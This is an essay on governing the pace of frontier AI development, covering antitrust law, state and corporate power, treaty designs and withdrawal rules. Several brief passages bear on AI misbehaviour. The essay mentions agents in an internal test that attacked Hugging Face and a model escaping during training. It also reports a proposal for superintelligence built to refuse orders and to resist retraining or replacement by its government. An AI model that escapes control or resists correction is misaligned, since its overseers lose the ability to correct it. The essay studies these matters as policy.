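Amodei's proposed law would apply only to frontier developers, so a small company that makes videos or medical software would be exempt. The law would pose the greatest risk to a company that has almost reached the frontier. Suppose that Mistral were about to cross the threshold with a model whose weights anyone could download. If the incumbents had written the safety standard around models that they run on their own servers, Mistral might have to change its whole business to meet it. An honest safety expert could still support that standard, because nobody can recall a downloaded model. The motives of a rule's supporters are therefore a poor test of the rule. It would be better to ask people with no stake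 in the result whether another rule could give the same protection with less burden on competitors.

Announcing restraint does not always hurt a company financially. Anthropic went public in November, and its shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the second essay, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*. One morning's trading proves little, but a listed company has to justify any large sacrifice to its shareholders. Homeland Security News Wire cites the Boeing 737 Max as a warning. Boeing was under pressure to catch up with Airbus and hid the aircraft's limitations, and people died.

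People outside the United States can also object that they have little say over these companies, however honest the executives are. Shareholders can remove a company's directors and American voters can change the law that governs it, but a nurse in Jakarta who relies on its model can do neither.

According to Diario TI, Amodei says self-regulation is insufficient because a single company that refuses to comply could endanger the public, and he wants a regulator with the power to block training runs and releases. OpenAI's Chris Lehane has also said, in a statement quoted by Newsday, that safety frameworks should develop through democratic institutions. Such statements are easy to make before there is a bill to support, and Chesterman observes that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory while opposing each specific proposal. But Amodei's proposals are specific enough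 to hold him to, and Congress will learn how firmly he supports them if it takes them up. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further and have a bill to ban superintelligent AI altogether, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

Rival developers should decide about their own models and about short emergency measures. When a rule is meant to last and to bind competitors, it would be better for a public authority to decide and for developers to supply evidence and drafts.

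### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Competition law might forbid the leading developers from slowing down together, even if they all wanted to. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an American law of 1890, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

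A pacing agreement could fall into the stricter category. Holland & Knight explain that a court could see it as a restriction on output, like an agreement between steelmakers to produce less steel. If the court found that restriction was the agreement's only purpose, a safety justification would be unlikely to save it. Wording also matters, because a promise to slow down collectively looks much worse than a promise to invest in safety research together while each company sets its own timetable.

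The rule of reason would not necessarily protect the companies. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled on a case in which a professional society had stopped engineers from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected a defence based on competition itself being harmful. Developers who want to slow down would make much the same argument, since they believe that racing one another leads them to take too many risks.

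An American exemption would not protect companies from European law, which is no more lenient. The EU's treaty expressly includes agreements that limit technical development among those it prohibits. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. But the Commission had earlier approved an agreement among washing-machine makers to stop selling the least efficient models, because buyers and the environment would benefit. A pacing agreement would need to be more like the washing-machine agreement, with a benefit that the companies could demonstrate. The EU would be a principal in any pacing agreement that affected its market, since it could allow or prohibit it.

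### Ways round competition law

A company that decides on its own to slow down has made no agreement with competitors, so Anthropic's 14-day wait is safe from this kind of antitrust claim. Competitors may also lobby together for a law that would slow them all, because American courts protect joint petitions to the government even when the law would reduce competition. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act partly protects joint research. Courts must judge such research under the rule of reason, and companies that register a project face lower damages if they lose. The Act could cover a shared laboratory for testing models, but it would hardly cover a promise to do less research.

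Government sponsorship could protect more agreements between developers from competition law. Holland & Knight quote a footnote in which Amodei suggests "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". Congress could pass an exemption modelled on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives companies a legal defence in competition cases if they act under a voluntary agreement that the government sponsors and supervises. Officials used the Act to coordinate medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic. However, an agreement under the Act has to serve national defence, and the Trump administration thinks national defence requires American companies to develop AI faster.

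If the companies cannot lawfully agree on a rule without a waiver, the US government can block the rule or attach conditions to it, which makes the government a principal rather than a mediator. Developers abroad would be affected by the rule but would have no part in setting it unless the US government invited them.

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse" and argues for a different structure for safety talks. The suspicion is reasonable, because executives who meet to discuss training schedules could easily go on to discuss prices or customers. The danger depends largely on what the exemption allows. A rule that every company waits 60 days before using a new model in research is simple to state and requires no discussion of prices. But an exemption that let the signatories decide which competitors were safe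 enough to receive chips would let them destroy a rival. Congress could limit an exemption for the 60-day wait to a fixed period, publish the agreement and require a competition official to attend every meeting. It could also invite an EU observer, which would reduce the risk that the EU later prohibited what the US had approved.

### Chesterman on private power

These disputes belong to a larger argument about whether authority has moved from states to firms. Chesterman thinks much of it has, because private companies make so many of the main decisions about frontier AI. A small number of firms also control the computing power, cloud services and models that everyone else depends on. He calls these firms "silicon sovereigns", a phrase from the title of an earlier essay (2025).

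He notes that the governments that adopted the Global Digital Compact of 2024 committed to making their digital laws comply with international law, but they only "call on" technology companies to respect human rights. The firms have also made a large part of the economy dependent on their success, so a government that restrains them may seriously harm its own economy. Mythos Preview fits his account well, since one company decided who would have a tool that defence ministries wanted.

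Chesterman says that states still have great power over markets, infrastructure and the firms themselves, but use it inconsistently. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced controls on exporting the weights of certain advanced models. The Trump administration declined to enforce them but kept restrictions on advanced chips. An early draft of its 2026 executive order on reviewing models before release would have required 90 days of testing, according to The Next Web, but the final version made the review voluntary. The government then kept its testing framework secret, which Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called "baffling" in Fortune (2026).

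### What states still control

In *States as Gatekeepers in Global Governance*, Kristina Daugirdas, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues that private actors take part in making international rules only when states let them, and that states can change their minds. She rejects the idea that corporations are the new sovereigns. For example, professional accountants from ten countries set up a private board to write standards for financial reports, and by 2010 more than a hundred countries had adopted them. Governments then faced complaints about who was writing the rules, and they created a public body to oversee the board. Governments could similarly place the standards that the White House Accord's signatories draft under public oversight.

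States can also act against the firms directly. In 2021 China's government cracked down on its digital platforms, and Chinese technology companies lost about a trillion dollars in market value. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company had limited military uses of its models. Emil Michael, the official responsible, said Anthropic does not get to "make the rules". Three months later the Commerce Department's export order took the company's two best models offline within hours. The EU controls access to its market, and US chip restrictions limit what Chinese developers can train.

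These cases refute the strong claim that firms are beyond the reach of governments, but they weaken Chesterman's argument less. Although a government can switch off a model in an evening, it cannot write safety tests for the next one that quickly, and it may not know the next model exists until the developer tells it. Most of Daugirdas's examples show states responding to what private actors had already done. If a frontier model escapes during training, the response may come too late.

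A state may also have power over corporations but not want to use it. Reis draws on a school of political economy which holds that states often prefer to rely on powerful corporations because these add to national strength. This describes the US government's behaviour in 2026 fairly well. The government punished Anthropic for restricting military use and stopped its models on security grounds, but it rejected a slowdown that the company's chief executive had asked for.

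The powers that Daugirdas describes are also very unevenly distributed, and Kenya has few of them. A Kenyan hospital barred from using a model is in the same position whether Anthropic or the US government made the decision. Shifting authority from firms back to their home states would help Kenya only if those states accepted some duty to consult it.

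## Proposed treaties: who would decide and who would join later

A treaty could oblige the home states to consult countries such as Kenya, or even give those countries a vote. Researchers have published several designs for an agreement on frontier AI, though no government has adopted one. Four of them give outsiders very different roles. Two would stop anyone from building superintelligence, and a third would make frontier training safer. The fourth, a bargaining plan rather than a treaty, is meant to win middle powers a share of the benefits.

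| Design | Who votes | Who verifies | Whom it binds | What happens to those outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A halt led by the United States and China | The United States and China, each with a veto | American and Chinese inspectors, and a technical body under both governments | Every party | They get no AI chips, and risk sanctions or attack if they pursue superintelligence |
| A coalition of middle powers | The members, when they negotiate the red lines and penalties | The members, under rules like those of the first design | The members | They face trade restrictions that can rise to complete economic isolation |
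| An inspection agency with chip access | Mainly the few states that supply advanced chips | The agency | Member states and the developers they regulate | They cannot import large numbers of advanced chips |
| A bargain with the United States | Nobody, since each deal needs both sides' consent | Each side watches the other | The United States and its partners, while the deal lasts | They depend on whatever access the United States or China offers |

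### Two votes for everyone

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted the most detailed design, a complete treaty with a commentary on each article. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. They doubt that companies will learn to control superintelligence before building it, and they think even a one-in-ten chance of human extinction would justify a halt, which might have to last for decades.

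The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the draft's limit. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need permission, and smaller ones would not. The ban starts below the present frontier because better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of about three each year. After four years at that rate, a run at the limit could achieve what now takes about 8 × 10²⁵ operations. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods, a step that Scher and colleagues regard as normally a bad idea but necessary here.

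To enforce these limits, governments have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each party would have to find every cluster more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 processors and place it in a facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. At a realistic speed, they would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so cheating on a small cluster would be slow. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and check whether operators were using them to run existing models or to train new ones.

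The United States and China would be the only founding members of the Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. Each could also veto decisions of the technical body that coordinates inspections. The council could invite other parties to its discussions, but they would have no vote. These parties could recommend amendments, which the council need not adopt, and attend a review conference every three years. An amendment would take effect for every party once the council members agreed on it.

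Suppose a university in Toronto owns sixteen H100s and wants to train a model with 5 × 10²² operations, which would take about five weeks. It first sends the technical body its code, its data and an estimate of the computation. An American and a Chinese inspector then visit, check that the university uses only approved training methods, and give signed permission. Either inspector can refuse, but the draft gives Canadian officials no equivalent power to approve the run.

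A government that joined would accept future rules as well as present ones. Kenya might ratify a limit of 10²⁴ operations, and a year later the United States and China could cut it to 10²³. Kenya would be a principal in deciding whether to join, but mostly an affected outsider afterwards. Scher and colleagues argue that the voting rules reflect where the power over AI lies, and that a treaty is easier to adapt when few parties have to agree. They also leave room for the council to grow. Their argument is convincing for an urgent change to a threshold, which the head of the technical body could impose for thirty days anyway, but a permanent amendment could wait for a vote of all the parties.

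The inspection rules also favour the two council members. A challenge inspection, a visit to a site suspected of cheating, needs the council's consensus. China could therefore block an inspection on its own territory, while South Korea would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours if both powers agreed. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a model for this part of the draft, challenge inspections go ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop them. To monitor the two powers, the draft relies on American and Chinese intelligence services watching each other, and the technical body would have to give both governments everything it learned. Other parties have no right to all of that information, so they would have to take much of the two powers' compliance on trust.

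Countries that stayed out would get no AI chips or chip-making equipment. If one of them seemed to be developing superintelligence, any party could take "protective actions" against it, including sabotage by hacking and military strikes on data centres. MIRI's *Summary* describes these actions as narrow, targeted operations for when other methods are ineffective. The parties would promise not to treat such an attack as aggression. But a treaty cannot take away the rights of a state that has not joined it, so the country under attack could still claim self-defence under the UN Charter.

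Small countries might hesitate because monitoring would cost a lot relative to the size of their economies. MIRI accepts this, and suggests that richer parties share the cost and offer supervised access to their computing clusters. The larger obstacle is that the two powers have so far agreed only on a dialogue and an incident channel. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and propose building up to it in stages, starting with measures to increase confidence and transparency.

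### A coalition that starts without the superpowers

A plan that eva b presented on the online forum LessWrong would begin with a coalition of middle powers, without waiting for the United States or China. Its designers think these countries can neither win a race to superintelligence nor stop one alone. Without a coalition, they may be left with what the designers call the "Vassal's Wager", in which they ally with a superpower and hope that it keeps control of its AI and still respects their sovereignty once AI has given it an overwhelming advantage.

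Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and limit imports of AI services from them. The treaty would define red lines for AI research and attach a penalty to each. If a state outside the system crossed the first line, members might tighten export controls. Further breaches would bring targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation. All members would act together so the target could not retaliate against just one of them.

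The treaty would take effect once its signatories had at least 20 per cent of the world's economic output and 20 per cent of its population, so governments could sign early without provoking a superpower before they were strong enough to resist it. A coalition could meet this threshold with much less control over chips than its size suggests. By a rough calculation, the EU and India would just qualify together, and they would control the Dutch machines that print the most advanced chips, but not the factories in Taiwan or the memory plants in South Korea.

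The middle powers would decide on their own trade measures, much as the EU decides on access to its market. The superpowers would have no vote and no duty to obey, but they would face these measures if they crossed the coalition's limits. The designers hope this would eventually change what each superpower wants. If the coalition grew large enough, either superpower could badly hurt its rival by joining, and the last one outside would be isolated.

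Verification would be harder than under the MIRI draft. The designers suggest that members adopt a system like that draft's rules on training, chips and research. Those rules assign many inspections to Americans and Chinese, so the coalition would have to train its own inspectors, who could enter only members' territory. To learn whether a laboratory in California had crossed a red line, members would need leaks, intelligence or the company's own admission. Since each breach has a fixed penalty, the most important decision left would be whether a breach had happened. The treaty would need a rule for settling disagreements about this, for example if India was convinced and Germany was not.

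The most extreme part of the plan would treat very dangerous AI research as equivalent to an imminent armed attack and let members claim a right of self-defence. That threat might be believable against a small country without nuclear weapons, but it would be hard to believe against the United States or China. If either government did believe it, the coalition might cause the war it hoped to avoid. The economic measures are more useful, though the plan's designers expect them to work best early. Later, a superpower that thinks it is about to win everything may accept almost any temporary loss.

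### Chip access in return for inspections

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a more immediate reward for membership, which is access to advanced chips. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would set safety standards for frontier training, check that members follow them, and help members share the benefits. A linked Secure Chips Agreement would stop its parties from exporting large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state the agency had not found compliant. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar rule for exports of nuclear material.

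The United Arab Emirates, for example, might want 100,000 advanced chips. It would first pass a law requiring developers to assess the risks of frontier training, and the agency would check that the law worked. The chips, each with its own identity number, could then go to a registered data centre. The agency could confirm that a chip had not moved by sending it a coded signal and timing the reply, which takes longer from further away. If the country later refused inspections, deliveries would stop. It could keep using the chips it had, but within a few years these would be too old for frontier work.

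Belfield thinks the chip agreement needs active participation from only five suppliers: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. They would decide most of what mattered, because importers cannot force them to sell. The agency would be a principal if the suppliers bound themselves to follow its findings, but an auxiliary if they only agreed to consider them. In the second case, the United States could still supply a friendly government that had failed its inspection. Importers should press for the binding promise, which would also protect them from losing chips over an unrelated dispute.

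The agency would probably consist of American allies, without China. Belfield thinks a wider membership would better prevent members from undercutting one another on safety, but expects rivalry, Chinese anger over chip controls and fear of espionage to rule it out. China would at least be able to regain access to chips by accepting inspections, an option the existing controls do not offer. Excluding China looks like a bigger problem than it did in 2024, because the best Chinese models have since come close to the American ones despite years of chip restrictions, and the agency would be unable to inspect some of the systems that most need inspection.

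Other countries might resent a system that lets some states hold a capability and denies it to others, as critics of the nuclear treaty have long complained. Smuggling would also become more profitable. Belfield replies that both problems already exist under the export controls. That is true, but a permanent treaty could make the division harder to undo. Speed is another concern, since the nuclear agency needed thirteen years to agree on its model inspection rules and Belfield expects the AI institutions to take years or decades.

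Bayer's *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* would control access to models instead of chips. Most customers reach a frontier model through an API, a connection that lets their software send requests to the developer's servers. An organisation launched by the EU would license these connections for high-risk models and revoke the licence of anyone who broke its rules. States could veto its founding standards but not its technical enforcement. Companies, researchers and civil society would have seats alongside states.

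Bayer's voting rule would prevent a home state from rescuing its own company after a violation. But the servers would still be under that state's law, as the American order of June 2026 showed, so the organisation could revoke a licence but be unable to disconnect anyone. Licensing would also miss models that companies use only internally. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test inside OpenAI and did not need a licensed connection.

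### Helping the United States in return for a share

Forethought, a research group, assumes that American companies will probably develop superintelligence first. It advises democracies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea to help the United States stay ahead of China, and to demand access to frontier AI in return. It says they should get the same commercial terms as American companies, and comparable access for their armed forces. The advice fits Leicht's view that middle powers should make themselves hard to replace.

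Forethought suggests several ways to deter a refusal. Middle powers could host secure data centres for American developers, buy large stakes in those developers and use their products widely, so that the companies would lobby Washington against cutting off their foreign customers. They could also support American foreign policy. If this failed, they should be prepared to turn to China and sell it the chips and chip-making equipment that the United States wanted. Forethought admits that this threat is far outside what politicians would now consider.

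Under this plan, each deal would need the consent of both sides, and no common body would vote. The middle power would decide what it gives, and the United States would decide what it gives in return. Countries without chips, capital or a large market would have little to offer, and the plan does not require the others to represent them. For example, a deal between the United States and Japan would do no more for Kenya than current arrangements do.

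The deals would also be hard to enforce once the United States no longer needed its partners. Forethought suggests that the partners demand "kill switches", which would let them destroy American data centres if Washington withdrew their access. It also proposes that developers build superintelligence to refuse any order to crush the middle powers. To rely on that refusal, other countries would have to know that no American government could retrain the system, replace it or bomb its servers. Forethought acknowledges that this would mean giving a machine lasting military and political power, and that Americans might think the idea insane. The proposal would also require a confidence in controlling superintelligence that Scher and colleagues say nobody has.

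Carrying out the threat to supply China would also speed up the world's second-largest AI programme and give Washington another reason to hurry. A government that mainly fears losing access might take that risk, but one that fears superintelligence would be increasing the danger it wants to avoid.

### The leverage of suppliers and markets

All four plans depend to some extent on a supply chain in which very few companies carry out the critical steps. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light to print the circuits of the most advanced processors. TSMC in Taiwan uses these machines to make about 90 per cent of the advanced processors for AI. The processors also need high-bandwidth memory, which comes almost entirely from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. No newcomer could copy this chain quickly, and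 developers have to keep buying new chips because each generation is soon outdated.

Middle powers also have leverage as customers. Forethought points out that AI creates value only in combination with factories, skilled workers, trusted brands and other assets, most of which are outside the United States. American developers would lose much of their potential revenue without foreign buyers. A joint refusal to buy would hurt them, but it would also deprive the buyers' own hospitals and firms of the best tools.

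A cut-off in supply would take effect slowly. The American companies that own most of the world's AI computing power could keep training models with it for years, and TSMC's factories could keep making chips for some time if ASML stopped selling new machines. A cut-off would have even less effect on China. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell its most advanced machines there, so the Netherlands has little more to withhold, and Chinese companies have had years to work on substitutes.

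The suppliers also depend on the United States. ASML's machines contain American parts, including a light source made in San Diego, and Nvidia designs most of the chips that TSMC makes. Taiwan and South Korea rely on American military support. A Taiwanese government that stopped deliveries to California would risk its own defence over the behaviour of an AI company. Taiwan's position in any treaty would also be awkward, because most governments do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could accept inspections without signing, as it does for nuclear material, but then the most important chip-making territory would have duties without even the limited rights of a party.

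The suppliers' leverage will probably shrink over time. TSMC has opened a factory in Arizona, and Forethought expects the United States to pull further ahead economically and militarily as its AI improves. The suppliers would therefore do best to state their terms before signing anything. Under the MIRI draft, for instance, the Netherlands and South Korea could ask for seats on the Executive Council as a condition of joining. The draft allows for this, since it mentions that states with specific leverage over AI development might become members.

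### When a party may leave

A government may refuse to join a treaty it cannot leave, but it will hesitate to rely on other members if it expects them to leave. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looks for rules that would address both problems. Finke assumes that China and NATO members have agreed to limit the computation used in training, and that some countries outside the agreement could still develop frontier AI, though they have far fewer resources.

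Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. These conditions must cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and the parties would have to agree on them. If they could not, they might extend the treaty for two years or end it. This would give Belgium and Canada a say that they lack under the MIRI draft, and perhaps a veto. Finke suggests that a smaller group of signatories could decide if general agreement seemed too unlikely.

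A fixed term is easy to verify and familiar to diplomats, but it gives companies a date to prepare for. A developer that expected the treaty to lapse could spend the last year collecting data and designing its next model, then start training the day after the treaty ended. Its rivals would suspect this and do the same. The parties might have to tighten the rules towards the end of the term, when support for them was weakest.

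Each party could also withdraw early, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events made this necessary. Finke gives the example of a country outside the treaty that has obtained enough chips for a frontier training run and begun to build a data centre. The fastest such centre so far took about four months to build, so a longer notice period might let the outsider catch up while members were still bound by the treaty. If no outsider were capable of this, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

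A four-month notice period suits a threat from outside the treaty better than mistrust between its members. A party that already has chips and data centres could give notice in January and begin a large training run in May, so the others would have to prepare for that possibility from the day they signed. Scher and colleagues try to prevent this by requiring twelve months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. The state would still be open to attack if it pursued superintelligence after leaving.

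The stricter rule would constrain South Korea more than the United States. An American president who had decided to leave the treaty seems very unlikely to let Chinese officials supervise the removal of the country's chip clusters. If South Korea left, it would have to give up the equipment of one of its largest industries. It would have considerable leverage before it joined and very little afterwards, while the United States could probably leave on its own terms at any time. A fairer rule might let a departing state keep its factories, subject to inspection, as long as it gave up the clusters it could use for a forbidden training run.

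Many arms control agreements let a party leave if it judges that extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. North Korea used such a clause in 2003 to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but many other parties do not recognise the withdrawal and hold that the treaty still binds it. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, citing the danger of attacks by terrorists and rogue states. It followed the treaty's procedure, but its exit showed that a great power can end a restraint on itself when its view of the danger changes. Views of AI change faster than views of missiles, so a similar clause in an AI treaty is likely to be used sooner.

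Finke's paper assumes that no party to the treaty can remotely stop another's chips, and that a great power that breaks the rules will lose mainly its reputation. Because this would make the treaty hard to enforce, a party should at least have to publish its evidence that an outsider is close to the frontier before the four months begin. The others could then check the claim and perhaps deal with the outsider together.

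### Picking off members one by one

The coalition of middle powers is most vulnerable before anyone crosses a red line, when the United States could approach its members separately, offering one a trade deal and threatening another with tariffs. The draft State Department letter on governments that join "duplicative initiatives" suggests how such pressure might begin. China has its own ways to apply pressure. A member under such pressure would have to compare what it would lose by resisting with what it would lose by leaving the coalition.

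A simple model shows what the comparison depends on. Let B be the benefit a member gets from the coalition, C the cost of the outside pressure it suffers for staying, and F the penalty the coalition imposes for leaving. Let p be the chance that its exit breaks the coalition. If the member stays, it gets B − C. If it leaves, it escapes the pressure and pays the penalty, but it still enjoys the benefit unless the coalition collapses, so it gets (1 − p) × B − F. It stays when the first amount is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to:

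p × B + F ≥ C

The numbers below are illustrative, because nobody has measured any of these quantities.

| Member's situation | p | B | F | C | p × B + F | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak penalty | 0.1 | 20 | 2 | 5 | 4 | Leaves |
| Stronger penalty | 0.1 | 20 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Stays |
| Greater fear of superintelligence | 0.1 | 50 | 2 | 5 | 7 | Stays |
| Same fear, but a very small country | 0.01 | 50 | 2 | 5 | 2.5 | Leaves |
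| Essential supplier | 0.8 | 20 | 2 | 5 | 18 | Stays |

In the first case, the member leaves even though the coalition benefits it four times as much as the pressure harms it. It expects the others to maintain the coalition and protect it from superintelligence anyway. If every member reasons this way, the coalition fails and they all lose the benefit.

The plan's designers accept that the objection is a good one and that their first version did not address it. Among other responses, they propose very heavy penalties for defecting, which corresponds to raising F from 2 to 4 in the second case. But the remaining members would have to enforce the penalties, and a trade embargo on a former partner would hurt their own exporters. Heavy penalties might also discourage governments from joining, since a country can't be penalized for leaving a treaty it never signed.

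Their other reply is that the coalition needs members who are deeply convinced of the danger, because a government that joined for superficial reasons would be easy to tempt away. Leaders who believed that even the best outcome of superintelligence would end their state's independence would be much harder to bribe, since no trade deal could make up for that loss. The third case supports this reply, but the fourth shows its limit. A small country may be just as frightened and still leave, because its membership hardly affects whether the coalition survives.

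The designers' plan to spread the burden of retaliation could help keep a member in the treaty when conviction is not enough. In the first case, the member would stay if the others paid it one unit of compensation, reducing C from 5 to 4. Nine partners could each contribute about 0.11. This is cheaper than punishing a defector and would not deter new members. It would become expensive only if the superpower pressured many members at once, which would also cost the superpower more.

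A superpower would gain most from detaching the essential supplier, the Netherlands, even though it looks safest in the table. The superpower could raise the pressure on it far above 5, and persuading it to leave might be enough to end the coalition. Spreading rumours could take less effort than imposing tariffs. If the Dutch government came to believe that Japan and Germany were about to leave, it would expect the coalition to collapse whatever it did. Its own exit would then make almost no difference, so p would fall towards zero and a pressure of 5 would be enough to make it leave. Members could guard against this by requiring long public notice of withdrawal, so that no government had to guess whether its partners were already negotiating to leave.
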